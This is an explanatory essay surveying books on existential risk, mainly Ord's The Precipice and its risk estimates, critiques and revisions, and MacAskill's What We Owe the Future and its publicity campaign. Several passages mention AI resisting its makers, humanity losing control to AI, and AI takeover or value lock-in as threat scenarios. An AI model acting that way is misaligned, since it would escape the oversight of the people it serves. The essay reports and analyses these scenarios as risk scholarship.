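*End Times* (2019), by the journalist Bryan Walsh, formerly of *Time* magazine, is another broad survey. It covers asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, disease, biotechnology, AI and extraterrestrial intelligence, and Walsh interviewed scientists and other scholars who work on them. He wrote as a reporter, for readers new to the subject, and opened with Derek Parfit's argument about future generations.

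Walsh was more hopeful than Rees had been in 2003. In 1994 people around the world followed the collision of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 with Jupiter, and governments then did more to track objects that might hit the Earth. Walsh suggested that they could deal with other risks as effectively. But risks such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology are harder to deal with, because controls on them have powerful opponents, whereas astronomers can find asteroids cheaply and nobody profits from leaving them unfound. *Science* and *Publishers Weekly* were among the journals that reviewed the book. It came out in August 2019, about four months before doctors in China identified the first cases of COVID-19.

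### Rees after 2003

Nearly ten years after the book, io9 asked Rees whether his odds had changed. He answered "It's about the same" and said that he still feared a serious setback to civilisation. He, the philosopher Huy Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had just founded the Cambridge project that became CSER. Bostrom told io9 that if the project succeeded, it might increase the world's total effort on securing humanity's long-term future by a fifth, which shows how few people worked on the subject.

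*The Economist* called Rees's *On the Future* (2018) "more sanguine" than the earlier book, but his tone had changed more than his forecast. He told Undark, in *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, that humanity was most unlikely to die out but would have a bumpy ride through the century and be lucky to avoid major setbacks. He had said nearly the same in 2003. Readers who believe he once predicted a 50 per cent chance of extinction may wrongly conclude that he changed his mind.

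Rees now divided the dangers into two groups: the pressure of a larger and more demanding population on the environment, and the misuse of new technology by a few people. "The global village will have its village idiots," he said in an interview quoted by CSER. He also called mass emigration to Mars a "dangerous delusion", though he still supported a few adventurers going there.

Stanley (2019), in *The perils of not thinking ahead*, admired the book's modesty and its attention to politics, but warned that it was too short to explain much of the science. Rees thought technology could give everyone a good life and that the obstacles were mainly political. He argued that politicians would act for people living fifty years from now only if a popular campaign pushed them.

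Rees (2021), in *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity this century?*, blamed the poor preparations for COVID-19 on politicians and voters who think locally and play down the long term. In September 2022 he told the *New Statesman* that this might be the century "where we as humans destroy ourselves". Lambert (2022), in *Martin Rees*, describes him as cheerful in person and more exasperated by politics than by the prospect of humanity's end.

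## What does The Precipice claim, and how sound is its one-in-six estimate?

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of each danger separately and then combined them, whereas Martin Rees had given a single set of odds for the whole century. Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had first worked on global poverty. He wrote the book to persuade general readers that protecting humanity's long-term potential should be a global priority.

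### Power without wisdom

Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, and for nearly all of that time only nature could have destroyed them. Ord thinks this changed in July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb. He calls the period since then "the Precipice". Like Carl Sagan, he thinks humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom. He argues that human power has grown exponentially on many measures, while few people would claim as much for our judgement or institutions. He doesn't want people to give up advanced technology.

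Ord thinks a period of such high risk must be short. If the risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have only about a 16 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years. According to *Book review*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagines that historians in the far future will remember our era as a Cuban Missile Crisis that went on for centuries.

Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours is about 200,000 years old, which is like being sixteen in an eighty-year life. A sixteen-year-old is strong enough to do serious damage and seldom plans far ahead. Ord thinks a civilisation has to learn prudence, as a person does.

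Ord gives several moral arguments, so that a reader who rejects one can still accept another. An existential catastrophe could kill everyone now alive, and it could prevent trillions of future lives. It would waste what past generations built and handed on. If there is no other intelligent life, it might also leave the universe with nobody to understand it.

Ord thinks governments hardly try to prevent these risks. *Toby Ord's 'The Precipice' is published!*, an announcement by a colleague who worked on the book, repeats his claim that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on protecting its future. Ord also notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than the average McDonald's. He wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low, before it begins a "Long Reflection"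 on what kind of future would be best.

### The table of risks

Ord gives the following chances of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
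| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **Total human-made risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** |

"Unaligned" AI means AI whose goals conflict with human values. Ord puts "naturally" in quotation marks because farming, cities and air travel affect how pandemics start and spread. The "other" risks are permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments.

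These odds cover more than extinction, though *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) introduced them as odds of extinction. It was a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity of which Ord was a trustee. Ord doubted that a hostile AI would want to kill everyone. He also dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable, so if greenhouse gases emitted this century made the end of civilisation in 2300 inevitable, he would count that as a catastrophe of this century.

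If the human-made risks are independent, multiplying the chances of escaping each one gives the chance of escaping them all. Those chances are 90 per cent for AI, 96.7 per cent each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, 98 per cent for the "other" risks, 99.9 per cent for each of three further risks, and 99.99 per cent for natural pandemics. The product is 82.2 per cent, which leaves a 17.8 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. The nearest simple fraction is one in six (16.7 per cent), since one in five is 20 per cent.

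The risks may not be independent. If hostility between great powers makes several of them worse, the bad outcomes will tend to occur in the same possible futures, and the total will be below 17.8 per cent. Ord warns readers that the lines don't add up exactly, partly for this kind of reason and partly because an exact total would suggest more precision than he claims.

AI accounts for slightly more than half of the total. Without it, the human-made risk would be 8.7 per cent. Removing nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural pandemics would still leave a total of 17.6 per cent. Nearly all of Ord's one in six therefore comes from AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and "other" risks.

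Ord thinks nuclear war matters more than its entry in his table of risks suggests. He estimates that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the century, mostly by making other dangers worse. For example, a frightened government might build engineered viruses or release an AI before testing it properly.

### Where the numbers come from

The estimates for natural risks have the best evidence. If nature had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about two in a billion. Ord concludes that natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)* also cites the fossil record, which shows five mass extinctions in 540 million years, or about one per million centuries. Astronomers have probably found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres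 across, and none of those found will hit Earth this century.

We can infer much less about human-made risks from past survival, because nuclear weapons are less than a century old and nobody has yet built the AI that Ord fears. He put the chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives his 10 per cent estimate for AI.

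Ord took the 50 per cent from the opinions of AI researchers. In the survey he used, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. A subset who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave 2138, which is beyond the hundred years his estimate covers. He reported this in an endnote, and the audiobook left out the endnotes. He had less evidence for the 20 per cent. He told the podcast that the chance of losing control was between 5 and 95 per cent, which would put his estimate of the risk from AI between 2.5 and 47.5 per cent.

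The figure for unforeseen risks is even more of a guess. Ord reasoned that it could not be tiny, because people a century ago would have struggled to predict today's greatest dangers. He also asked why it was not higher, and admitted that he was less able to answer that.

Ord kept these figures apart from the scientific evidence in the earlier chapters and told readers not to treat them as objective. They are his considered judgements, and he gave them because he thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a danger "serious" for a whole book without saying whether he meant one in ten or one in a million. He expected each estimate to be right to within an order of magnitude and said it could easily be three times too high or too low. If all his estimates for human-made risks were three times too high, the total would be about 6 per cent, and if they were three times too low, it would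 be about 47 per cent.

Ord's one-in-six estimate also assumes that humanity will respond to the danger. He thought the chance of catastrophe would be about one in three if people kept mostly ignoring these risks, but he halved it because he expected alarming near misses to make governments act. He compared one in six to Russian roulette, and one in three to Russian roulette with two bullets.

### Objections to the estimates

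*Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concentrates on AI and engineered pandemics, where lower estimates would reduce Ord's total the most. An extinction-level pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of people, whereas the worst strain of Ebola kills about 90 per cent of those it infects. The essay divides the pandemic risk into five steps, with a 1 per cent chance that a pathogen capable of extinction is possible, 10 per cent that anyone learns to make it this century, 20 per cent that somebody makes and releases it, and 10 per cent each that public health measures and medicine fail. Multiplying these gives two in a million, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's one in 30. The essay puts the risk from AI at 5 in 10,000, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate.

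Multiplying steps shows where people disagree, but it can also make a risk look too small. Someone able to design the perfect pathogen might also design it to evade vaccines, so the last two steps could each have a much higher than 10 per cent chance of failing. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the answer would be one in 20,000, still far below Ord's estimate. The main disagreement is about the first step, because a biologist who thought such a pathogen was probably possible would reject the 1 per cent and end up much closer to Ord's estimate.

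The essay does not ask readers to take these numbers very seriously. Its stated aim is to show how an estimate could be made open to criticism. Ord explains how he reached his figure for AI but not his figure for pandemics. He writes that he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages, which leaves readers to trust him.

Ord's best reply concerns model uncertainty, the chance that an argument is wrong. He made this case in 2010 with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure of the essay's reasoning about pandemics, but would put the risk at one in 100 if that reasoning is wrong. The 5 per cent chance of error then contributes one in 2,000, which is 250 times the essay's own figure. Very small estimates are therefore hard to defend when the subject is poorly understood. But one in 2,000 is still much lower than Ord's one in 30, so he also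 needs positive evidence for his estimate.

Koehler raised a related worry in the interview, that if uncertainty makes a danger more alarming, people should fear most the things nobody has thought of. Ord accepted that there must be some argument for taking a danger seriously. For AI, he argued that humans dominate other species because of their mental abilities, and that a machine might resist its makers for reasons Nick Bostrom and others had given. He still rejected the idea that a sceptic may start from a probability of almost zero and demand proof.

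David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the broadest case against the numbers. His blog series *Exaggerating the risks* argues that leading effective altruists overestimate many dangers, and it takes Ord's figure for climate change as its first case. He also discusses how to reason about these dangers in *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical.

Ord began his research expecting to show that climate change could not be much of an existential risk. He found good evidence that carbon dioxide could not boil away the oceans, but scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse" that might warm the planet by about 40°C. Because he could not rule out such disasters, he settled on a risk of one in 1,000. Thorstad thinks the evidence in the book does not support a number that high. Being unable to rule something out is also compatible with a risk of one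 in a million. *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report, estimates that the most likely warming on current policy is about 2.7°C, and that the chance of 6°C, once estimated at above 10 per cent, is now well below 1 per cent. Its models seldom give a direct risk of extinction above one in 100,000, though it separately considers indirect dangers, such as wars that warming might help to cause.

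A 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Ord's, put the risk from nuclear war at 0.005 per cent, about 20 times lower than Ord's figure, and the risk from supervolcanoes at 0.00003 per cent, about 300 times lower. Ord later said that scientists know of no way for a war with present arsenals to cause extinction.

Corrections of this kind hardly change Ord's total, because the risks they apply to contribute so little to it. They matter more as a test of his method. If he overestimates dangers that scientists understand fairly well, he may also overestimate the risk from AI, where there is less evidence to constrain his estimate.

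Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement and became one of its harshest critics, accused Ord of choosing the odds of Russian roulette for effect. The table is a partial defence, since its individual estimates combine to about one in six. But Ord chose those estimates too, and an outsider can't know whether he would have published one in seven. The comparison is also misleading because a player of Russian roulette can work out the odds by counting the chambers, whereas Ord's number expresses one person's degree of belief.

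*A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote during a training exercise for effective altruists, questions whether anybody can make such estimates. The four cite Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts, in which experts often did worse than simple rules, and say they found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead. They praise the way Ord combined the risks but disagree about whether unreliable numbers are better than none.

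When nobody knows which dangers are easier to reduce, Ord recommends spending on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. On his figures, AI would receive about half of the budget and nuclear war about 0.5 per cent. An error in the AI estimate would therefore misdirect a great deal of money.

### Does a lower number matter?

Someone who accepts the critics' figures might still think existential risk deserves much more attention. Ord gives a simple model in which the risk is the same every century and people can reduce it only in their own century. At a risk of one in six, humanity lasts six more centuries on average, and at one in 100 it lasts 100. Removing this century's risk therefore gains one-sixth of six centuries or one-hundredth of 100 centuries. Both equal one century, so in this model the value of removing this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is.

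But Ord describes a vast future, and removing the present risk would gain far more than one century only if the risk is high now and falls later. If it were one in six this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, removing the present risk would gain about 1,700 centuries. Ord hopes that institutions will bring the later risk down, but Thorstad doubts that there are good reasons to expect this. The *Critical review* adds that Ord needs a high estimate to claim that this period is uniquely dangerous, though not to claim that the risks deserve more effort.

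### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic test, a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions. Participants first gave their own estimates, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute rewarded good arguments as well as good forecasts. It defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 by 2100. The median answers were as follows.

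| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Experts: extinction | Superforecasters: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 6% | 1% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Ord counts more than extinction, and his period is about twenty years longer. The wider definition matters most for AI, because he thinks humanity could lose control to AI and still survive. A median also doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are, whereas Ord averages over the possibilities he considers. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that the AI risk is one in 1,000, but otherwise puts it at 95 per cent, would report an average of nearly 10 per cent.

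Even so, these differences can't easily explain why Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the superforecasters'. On nuclear war, where Ord's critics accuse him of exaggerating, the superforecasters nearly agreed with him and the experts gave a higher figure. Many of the experts had links to effective altruism, so a selection effect may have raised their estimates.

Few people changed their minds after months of argument. In a later project, the institute asked two small groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical, to work through their differences over eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

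Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. They also underestimated progress in AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it is not direct evidence about whether it will be dangerous.

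Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, which is close to Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. The mean was about 14 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2047, earlier than previously forecast, but put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI lies between the researchers' median and mean, though their expertise is in building AI, not forecasting its effects.

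### The launch and the pandemic

Bloomsbury published *The Precipice* in Britain on 5 March 2020. The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic six days later, and the American edition came out on 24 March, the day after Britain went into lockdown. Ord lost his book tour, but the pandemic made his subject topical. The *Guardian* published an extract about pandemics, which Wiblin and colleagues say was the most-read article on its American site on the day of the launch.

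Ord finished *The Precipice* before anyone had heard of COVID-19. Readers who bought the book because of the disease found a table that put the existential risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 and the risk from engineered ones at more than 300 times that. Ord did not think COVID-19 was an existential risk. He later put its death toll at more than 25 million people, about 0.3 per cent of the world's population.

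### Ord's revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed four of his largest risks. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario, and climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range had been 1.5–4.5°C and was now 2.5–4°C. Most of the existential risk had come from the chance of extreme warming, so the narrower range reduced that risk.

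Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for arms control work, had withdrawn from the field. He expected stockpiles to grow again. Their smaller size in 2020 had been one of his reasons for keeping his estimate of nuclear risk at one in 1,000.

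Ord's verdict on AI was mixed. In 2020 he had worried about machines that learned to win games, because nobody knew how to teach them human values. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including plenty about values, and he took some comfort that they did not pursue goals of their own by default. But he expected people to turn them into agents, which developers have since done. Competition between the largest technology companies worried him, but he welcomed how quickly governments had taken up the subject in 2023.

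The lessons of the pandemic were also mixed. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, whereas the fastest earlier one, for mumps, had taken about four. But countries united against the virus for only a few months, and Ord found spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

Ord halved the risk from one in three to one in six on the assumption that governments would take existential risk more seriously after a near miss. He called COVID-19 a "warning shot" but admitted that the response was weaker than he had expected. He still published no new figures in 2024, explaining that he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none of the four risks had changed that much.

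## What does What We Owe the Future argue?

Toby Ord was mainly concerned with how humanity can survive the next hundred years. In 2022, his fellow effective altruist William MacAskill asked more broadly what people alive today can do for everyone who will live after them. MacAskill once believed that effective altruists should concentrate on the global poor. According to *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), MacAskill wanted to make the case for longtermism that would have convinced him ten years earlier.

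MacAskill argues that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority because future people count, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives better.

### What the premises need

*What We Owe the Future* argues that future people count. MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hike and leaving the pieces on the trail, where a child later cuts herself. He thinks the harm is equally bad whether it happens in a week or a century. He accepts that people may favour those close to them and repay those who have helped them, so he claims only that future people matter significantly, not that we owe strangers in the distant future as much as our own families.

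The child in this example will exist whatever the hiker does. Preventing extinction, by contrast, allows people to exist who otherwise never would. To count their lives as a gain, MacAskill also needs the claim that creating happy people is good, which he does not defend until chapter eight.

There could be a very large number of future people because humanity is young. If it lasts as long as a typical mammal species and the population stays near eight billion, about 80 trillion more people will live, or 10,000 for each person alive today. If humanity lasts another 500 million years on Earth, the total would be about 50 quadrillion (5 × 10^16), five times Nick Bostrom's figure. Even a 10 per cent chance of surviving for 500 million years gives humanity a life expectancy of 50 million years, so MacAskill doesn't have to show that it will last that long.

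The claim that we can make future lives better depends on our actions having lasting effects. Someone in 1500 who wanted to help the people of today would have had little idea what to do. In an August 2022 podcast with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had looked for technologies that had become permanent by historical accident and found almost none. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, but he pointed out that anybody who expected to type for a million years would take the time to find the best layout. Values are harder to replace, because people judge alternatives by the values they already hold.

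Any large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. As Plant explains, this means we can hardly improve the far future for any particular person and can only cause different people to live in it. MacAskill therefore has to say that a world of happier people is better even if it is better for nobody in particular.

MacAskill defends only weak longtermism in the book, although *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) had defended the strong form. He told 80,000 Hours that he was much more confident of the weak form. He guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources on protecting future generations, and said he would be very happy with 1 per cent.

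### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill judges the long-term importance of an event by three qualities of the state of affairs it brings about. Significance is how much better or worse that state makes the world at any one time. Persistence is how long the state lasts. Contingency is how far the state depended on the event, rather than being likely to come about anyway.

The novel *Jane Eyre* is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill contrasts it with the extinction of the glyptodont, a large armoured mammal, about 12,000 years ago. The extinction is permanent but was probably not very contingent, because if the hunters who killed the last glyptodonts had spared them, others would have killed them later.

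*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) turns this into a formula. Contingency is the share of the state's total duration, from 0 to 1, that would not have happened without the event. Significance is the average value per year during that extra time. The value of the event is significance × persistence × contingency.

MacAskill's longest example is the abolition of slavery. *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023) explains that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all regarded it as a fixed part of how the world worked. MacAskill gives much of the credit for the change to Quakers such as Benjamin Lay, who was four feet tall, lived in a cave near Philadelphia and boycotted everything enslaved people produced. Lay once stood barefoot in the snow outside a Quaker meeting. When passers-by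 worried about him, he replied that enslaved people had to work outdoors all winter dressed as he was.

Abolition was plainly significant, so the dispute is about whether it was contingent. MacAskill challenges the common assumption that slavery ended because it was no longer profitable, using figures that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in his *Book review* of *What We Owe the Future*. Shortly before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined. The price of sugar in Britain then rose by about half, and the government spent £20 million, or 40 per cent of the Treasury's annual expenditure, on compensating slave owners.

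The historian David Eltis offers a better rival explanation, that the spread of liberal and free-market ideas made abolition very likely. MacAskill replies that societies can live with inconsistent moral views for a long time. People today, for example, are outraged by cruelty to dogs but eat animals from factory farms. He tentatively sides with another historian, Christopher Brown, who calls the British antislavery movement "a historical accident".

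As an invented example, suppose that the end of slavery is worth the same amount every year for a million years. If the campaigners only brought it forward by 300 years, which Plant considers a generous estimate, they gained 300 years of freedom, and the contingency of abolition is 300 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0003. But if there was also a one-in-ten chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, the expected gain is about 100,000 years and the contingency about 0.1. Nearly all the long-term value of abolition therefore comes from the chance that slavery would never have ended, and historians have no way to measure that chance.

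### Changing values before they set

MacAskill compares the present to molten glass in a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes. While the glass is hot, people can shape it into something beautiful or deformed, or it may shatter. Once it cools, it is much harder to change. He thinks values often harden in the same way. In ancient China, Confucians competed with several other schools of thought until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism, which then remained influential for some two thousand years.

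He gives two reasons for thinking that values are unusually easy to shape now. The first is the speed of change. The world economy once took many centuries to double, but its most recent doubling took 19 years. Growth this fast cannot last long by historical standards. Alexander calculates that growth of 2 per cent a year for ten thousand years would make the economy 10^86 times larger, but there are only about 10^67 atoms within reach. The values people hold when growth slows may then last through a much longer and more stable period.

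The other reason is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a human can. MacAskill fears it could concentrate power in one company, one country or the AI systems themselves. A human dictator eventually dies, and his successors may abandon his ideas, but people can copy software indefinitely. A regime that used AI for surveillance and enforcement might therefore keep its values in force forever, which MacAskill calls "value lock-in".

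If today's values contain errors as serious as the past acceptance of slavery, locking them in would be a disaster even if most people now approve of them. MacAskill therefore wants to delay lock-in and encourage what he calls moral exploration. He supports liberal institutions, which let people argue about values, and suggests that countries could experiment with different systems of government, for example in charter cities with their own laws.

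### Extinction, collapse and stagnation

MacAskill also considers how to ensure that humanity has a long future. He worries most about engineered pandemics, because biotechnology may soon allow someone to make a virus as lethal as Ebola and as contagious as measles. He cites the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users put the chance of a pandemic that kills more than 95 per cent of people this century at almost 1 per cent. But he thinks it would be hard to kill everyone, since an island country such as New Zealand might close its borders in time. Alexander says MacAskill deliberately plays down biological weapons, because al-Qaeda apparently began a weapons programme after reading alarming articles about them in the Western press.

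MacAskill uses "collapse" to mean that humanity loses the ability to make most industrial technology. He thinks humanity would probably recover even if a disaster killed 99 per cent of people. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, trams ran again within three days, and the Bank of Japan, 380 metres from the point below the explosion, reopened within two. The survivors of a worldwide disaster would also have the seeds of modern crops and would know that farming was possible.

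MacAskill's main doubt about whether people could industrialise again concerns coal. Early steam engines pumped water out of mines, which made coal cheaper and so made it worthwhile to build more and better engines. People have since burned most of the coal near the surface. Charcoal can replace it for some purposes, as in Brazil's steel industry, but perhaps not in the inefficient engines that would start a new industrial revolution. He thinks enough accessible coal may remain to industrialise once more, which gives people a reason besides climate change to leave it in the ground.

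Stagnation would mean that technological progress stopped for centuries or longer. New ideas are getting harder to find, and falling birth rates will eventually reduce the number of researchers. MacAskill worries that humanity could get stuck with weapons that can destroy it and without good defences against them. The longer that lasted, the more likely a catastrophe would become, which is also why Ord thinks a period of high risk must be short. MacAskill therefore favours technological progress, although it may bring new weapons as well as new defences.

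### Is it good to create happy people?

If humanity died out painlessly, nobody would be left to miss the future. Many people therefore think extinction is bad only for those alive when it happens. This view rests on what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. In Jan Narveson's well-known slogan, morality favours making people happy but is indifferent to making happy people.

MacAskill rejects the view that creating a person who would have a good life is morally neutral. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a child who would suffer terribly for its whole life. If a very bad life counts against creating someone, he argues, a wonderful life should count in favour.

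He also gives a more formal argument, in which the child's illness becomes gradually milder until having the child is exactly as good as having no child. Most people still think a healthy child would be better than one with this mild illness, which is why a pregnant woman corrects a vitamin deficiency. If so, a healthy child is also better than no child, because having no child is exactly as good as having the mildly ill one. A defender of neutrality has to reject one of these steps, perhaps by denying that having an ill child and having no child are ever exactly equal.

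MacAskill is drawn to the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it. This view leads to what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Alexander explains the steps using a scale on which 100 is the happiest possible life and 0 is a life that a person is indifferent about living. World A has five billion people at 100. World B adds five billion people at 80 without making the first group worse off, so it seems better than A. World C has ten billion people, all at 95. It is more equal than B and has a higher average (95 rather than 90), so it seems better again.

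Repeating these steps enough times leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than World A. On the total view, 50 trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 are exactly as good as five billion people at 100, so adding one more person at 0.01 makes the larger world better.

The obvious ways to avoid this conclusion have problems of their own. One is to judge a world by its average happiness. But then, if five billion people lived in torment at -100, creating five billion more at -90 would be an improvement. Another is to say that a new life adds value only above some threshold, such as 10, and counts for its happiness minus 10. Creating one tormented person at -100 would then be better than creating 100 mildly happy people at 5, because the loss would be 110 rather than 500.

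MacAskill adopts a threshold because he is uncertain which moral theory is right, but he sets it so low that Plant treats his position as practically the same as the total view. He accepts that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small flourishing one. He admits this is unintuitive, but he and 28 other philosophers signed a public statement that implying this conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. He uses the total view to compare possible worlds and does not propose that anyone try to create the larger one.

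A large future is good only if most lives in it are good. MacAskill discusses this in his ninth chapter, noting that nearly 80 billion land animals are killed for food every year after lives of fear and suffering. He still expects the future to be good on balance, partly because almost everyone wants a better world and technology gives people more power to build one. This expectation is the most speculative step in his case for preventing extinction.

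### How it differs from *The Precipice*

Ord gave several moral reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as the deaths of people now alive, and included a table of probabilities. MacAskill wanted to persuade general readers that future people matter and that we can help them, so his book has no such table. He later acknowledged that he had written little about which problem should come first. Ord suggested dividing money between the risks according to their size, whereas MacAskill compares longtermists to explorers without a map. He says they should do what seems good in most circumstances, keep their options open and learn more. He thinks readers can do the most good through their choice of career, followed by donations, political activism, spreading good ideas and having children.

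MacAskill devotes two chapters to values and one to extinction. He thinks extinction is hard to bring about and collapse is usually reversible, but a bad set of values might last as long as humanity does. Ord covered every form of existential catastrophe, but he included permanent dystopia only as part of a category of "other" risks, to which he gave a combined 1-in-50 chance.

Ord and MacAskill also treat AI differently. Ord rated unaligned AI the largest single risk, at one in ten. MacAskill discusses AI mainly as something that could make values permanent. He thinks an AI takeover would not be extinction in the usual sense, because the AI would survive, so the outcome would depend on what the AI valued. He told readers at the launch that he would have written much more about AI for an audience of effective altruists, but was comparatively sceptical that it would arrive very soon.

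MacAskill has since developed the distinction between a longer future and a better one in a series of essays, some with co-authors. He separates survival, which means avoiding a future of almost no value, from flourishing, which means making the future better if humanity survives, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving but would then achieve only a fifth of what it could, removing all risk to survival would raise the expected value of the future from 18 to 20 per cent of the maximum. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 90 per cent.

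## How was What We Owe the Future publicised?

MacAskill hoped that *What We Owe the Future* would do for future generations what Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) had done for animals. To do that, it had to reach people who never buy philosophy books, so he and his colleagues began publicising it more than four months before publication.

On launch day MacAskill wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had put about three and a half times as much work into the book as into *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 introduction to effective altruism. His team had still done more of the work than he had. Nine people had worked on the book at different times, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, later known for his essays on the race to build advanced AI. The journalist A. J. Jacobs advised on storytelling and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on strategy and style. Once the book was written, Abie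 Rohrig joined to run the publicity.

### The drive for pre-orders

The campaign began among effective altruists in the spring of 2022. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill told them that pre-ordering the book was probably the most useful thing they could do for the launch. He called a place on the *New York Times* bestseller list "a huge win", because journalists and book buyers pay attention to the list.

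The list ranks books by their sales in a single week, and pre-orders count towards the first week. Suppose 5,000 people intend to buy a book. If their purchases are spread evenly over ten weeks, it sells 500 copies a week and probably never reaches the list. If they all pre-order it, all 5,000 sales count towards the first week and it may reach the list, although it has the same number of readers.

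MacAskill cited a 2004 study that found appearing on the list raised a book's first-year sales by 13 or 14 per cent on average, and by 57 per cent for first-time authors. The lower figure is the better guide here because he had already published a trade book.

Early orders also affect how many copies are printed. MacAskill feared that booksellers would see his work as "just another philosophy book", order few copies and make no effort to sell them. According to a member of his team, the publisher had at first planned a print run typical of a philosophy book. *Superintelligence* had run out of stock after Elon Musk recommended it in 2014, and lost sales as a result. A reprint can take more than a month, by which time the publicity may be over.

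The team therefore advised supporters to buy the hardback rather than the e-book, because the hardback list gets more attention for new titles. Eight randomly chosen people who sent in a receipt would win a video call with MacAskill. The team asked supporters whose followers were mostly outside the movement to wait until nearer publication to promote the book, since few people buy a book months ahead. It planned a separate appeal to the general public from mid-June. On launch day MacAskill explained that he was sharing different shop links in different places because sales spread across several booksellers help a book's ranking.

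Rohrig also asked forum readers for ideas. He was considering free bookmarks with a QR code for the movement's conferences. He told them that the critical sales were "organic" ones, meaning orders of 20 copies or fewer from individual accounts, without reimbursement, and that large giveaways could wait until after the launch. One reader suggested a website that would refund people who bought up to ten copies. Another had already warned that a place on the list was not worth any damage to the movement's reputation.

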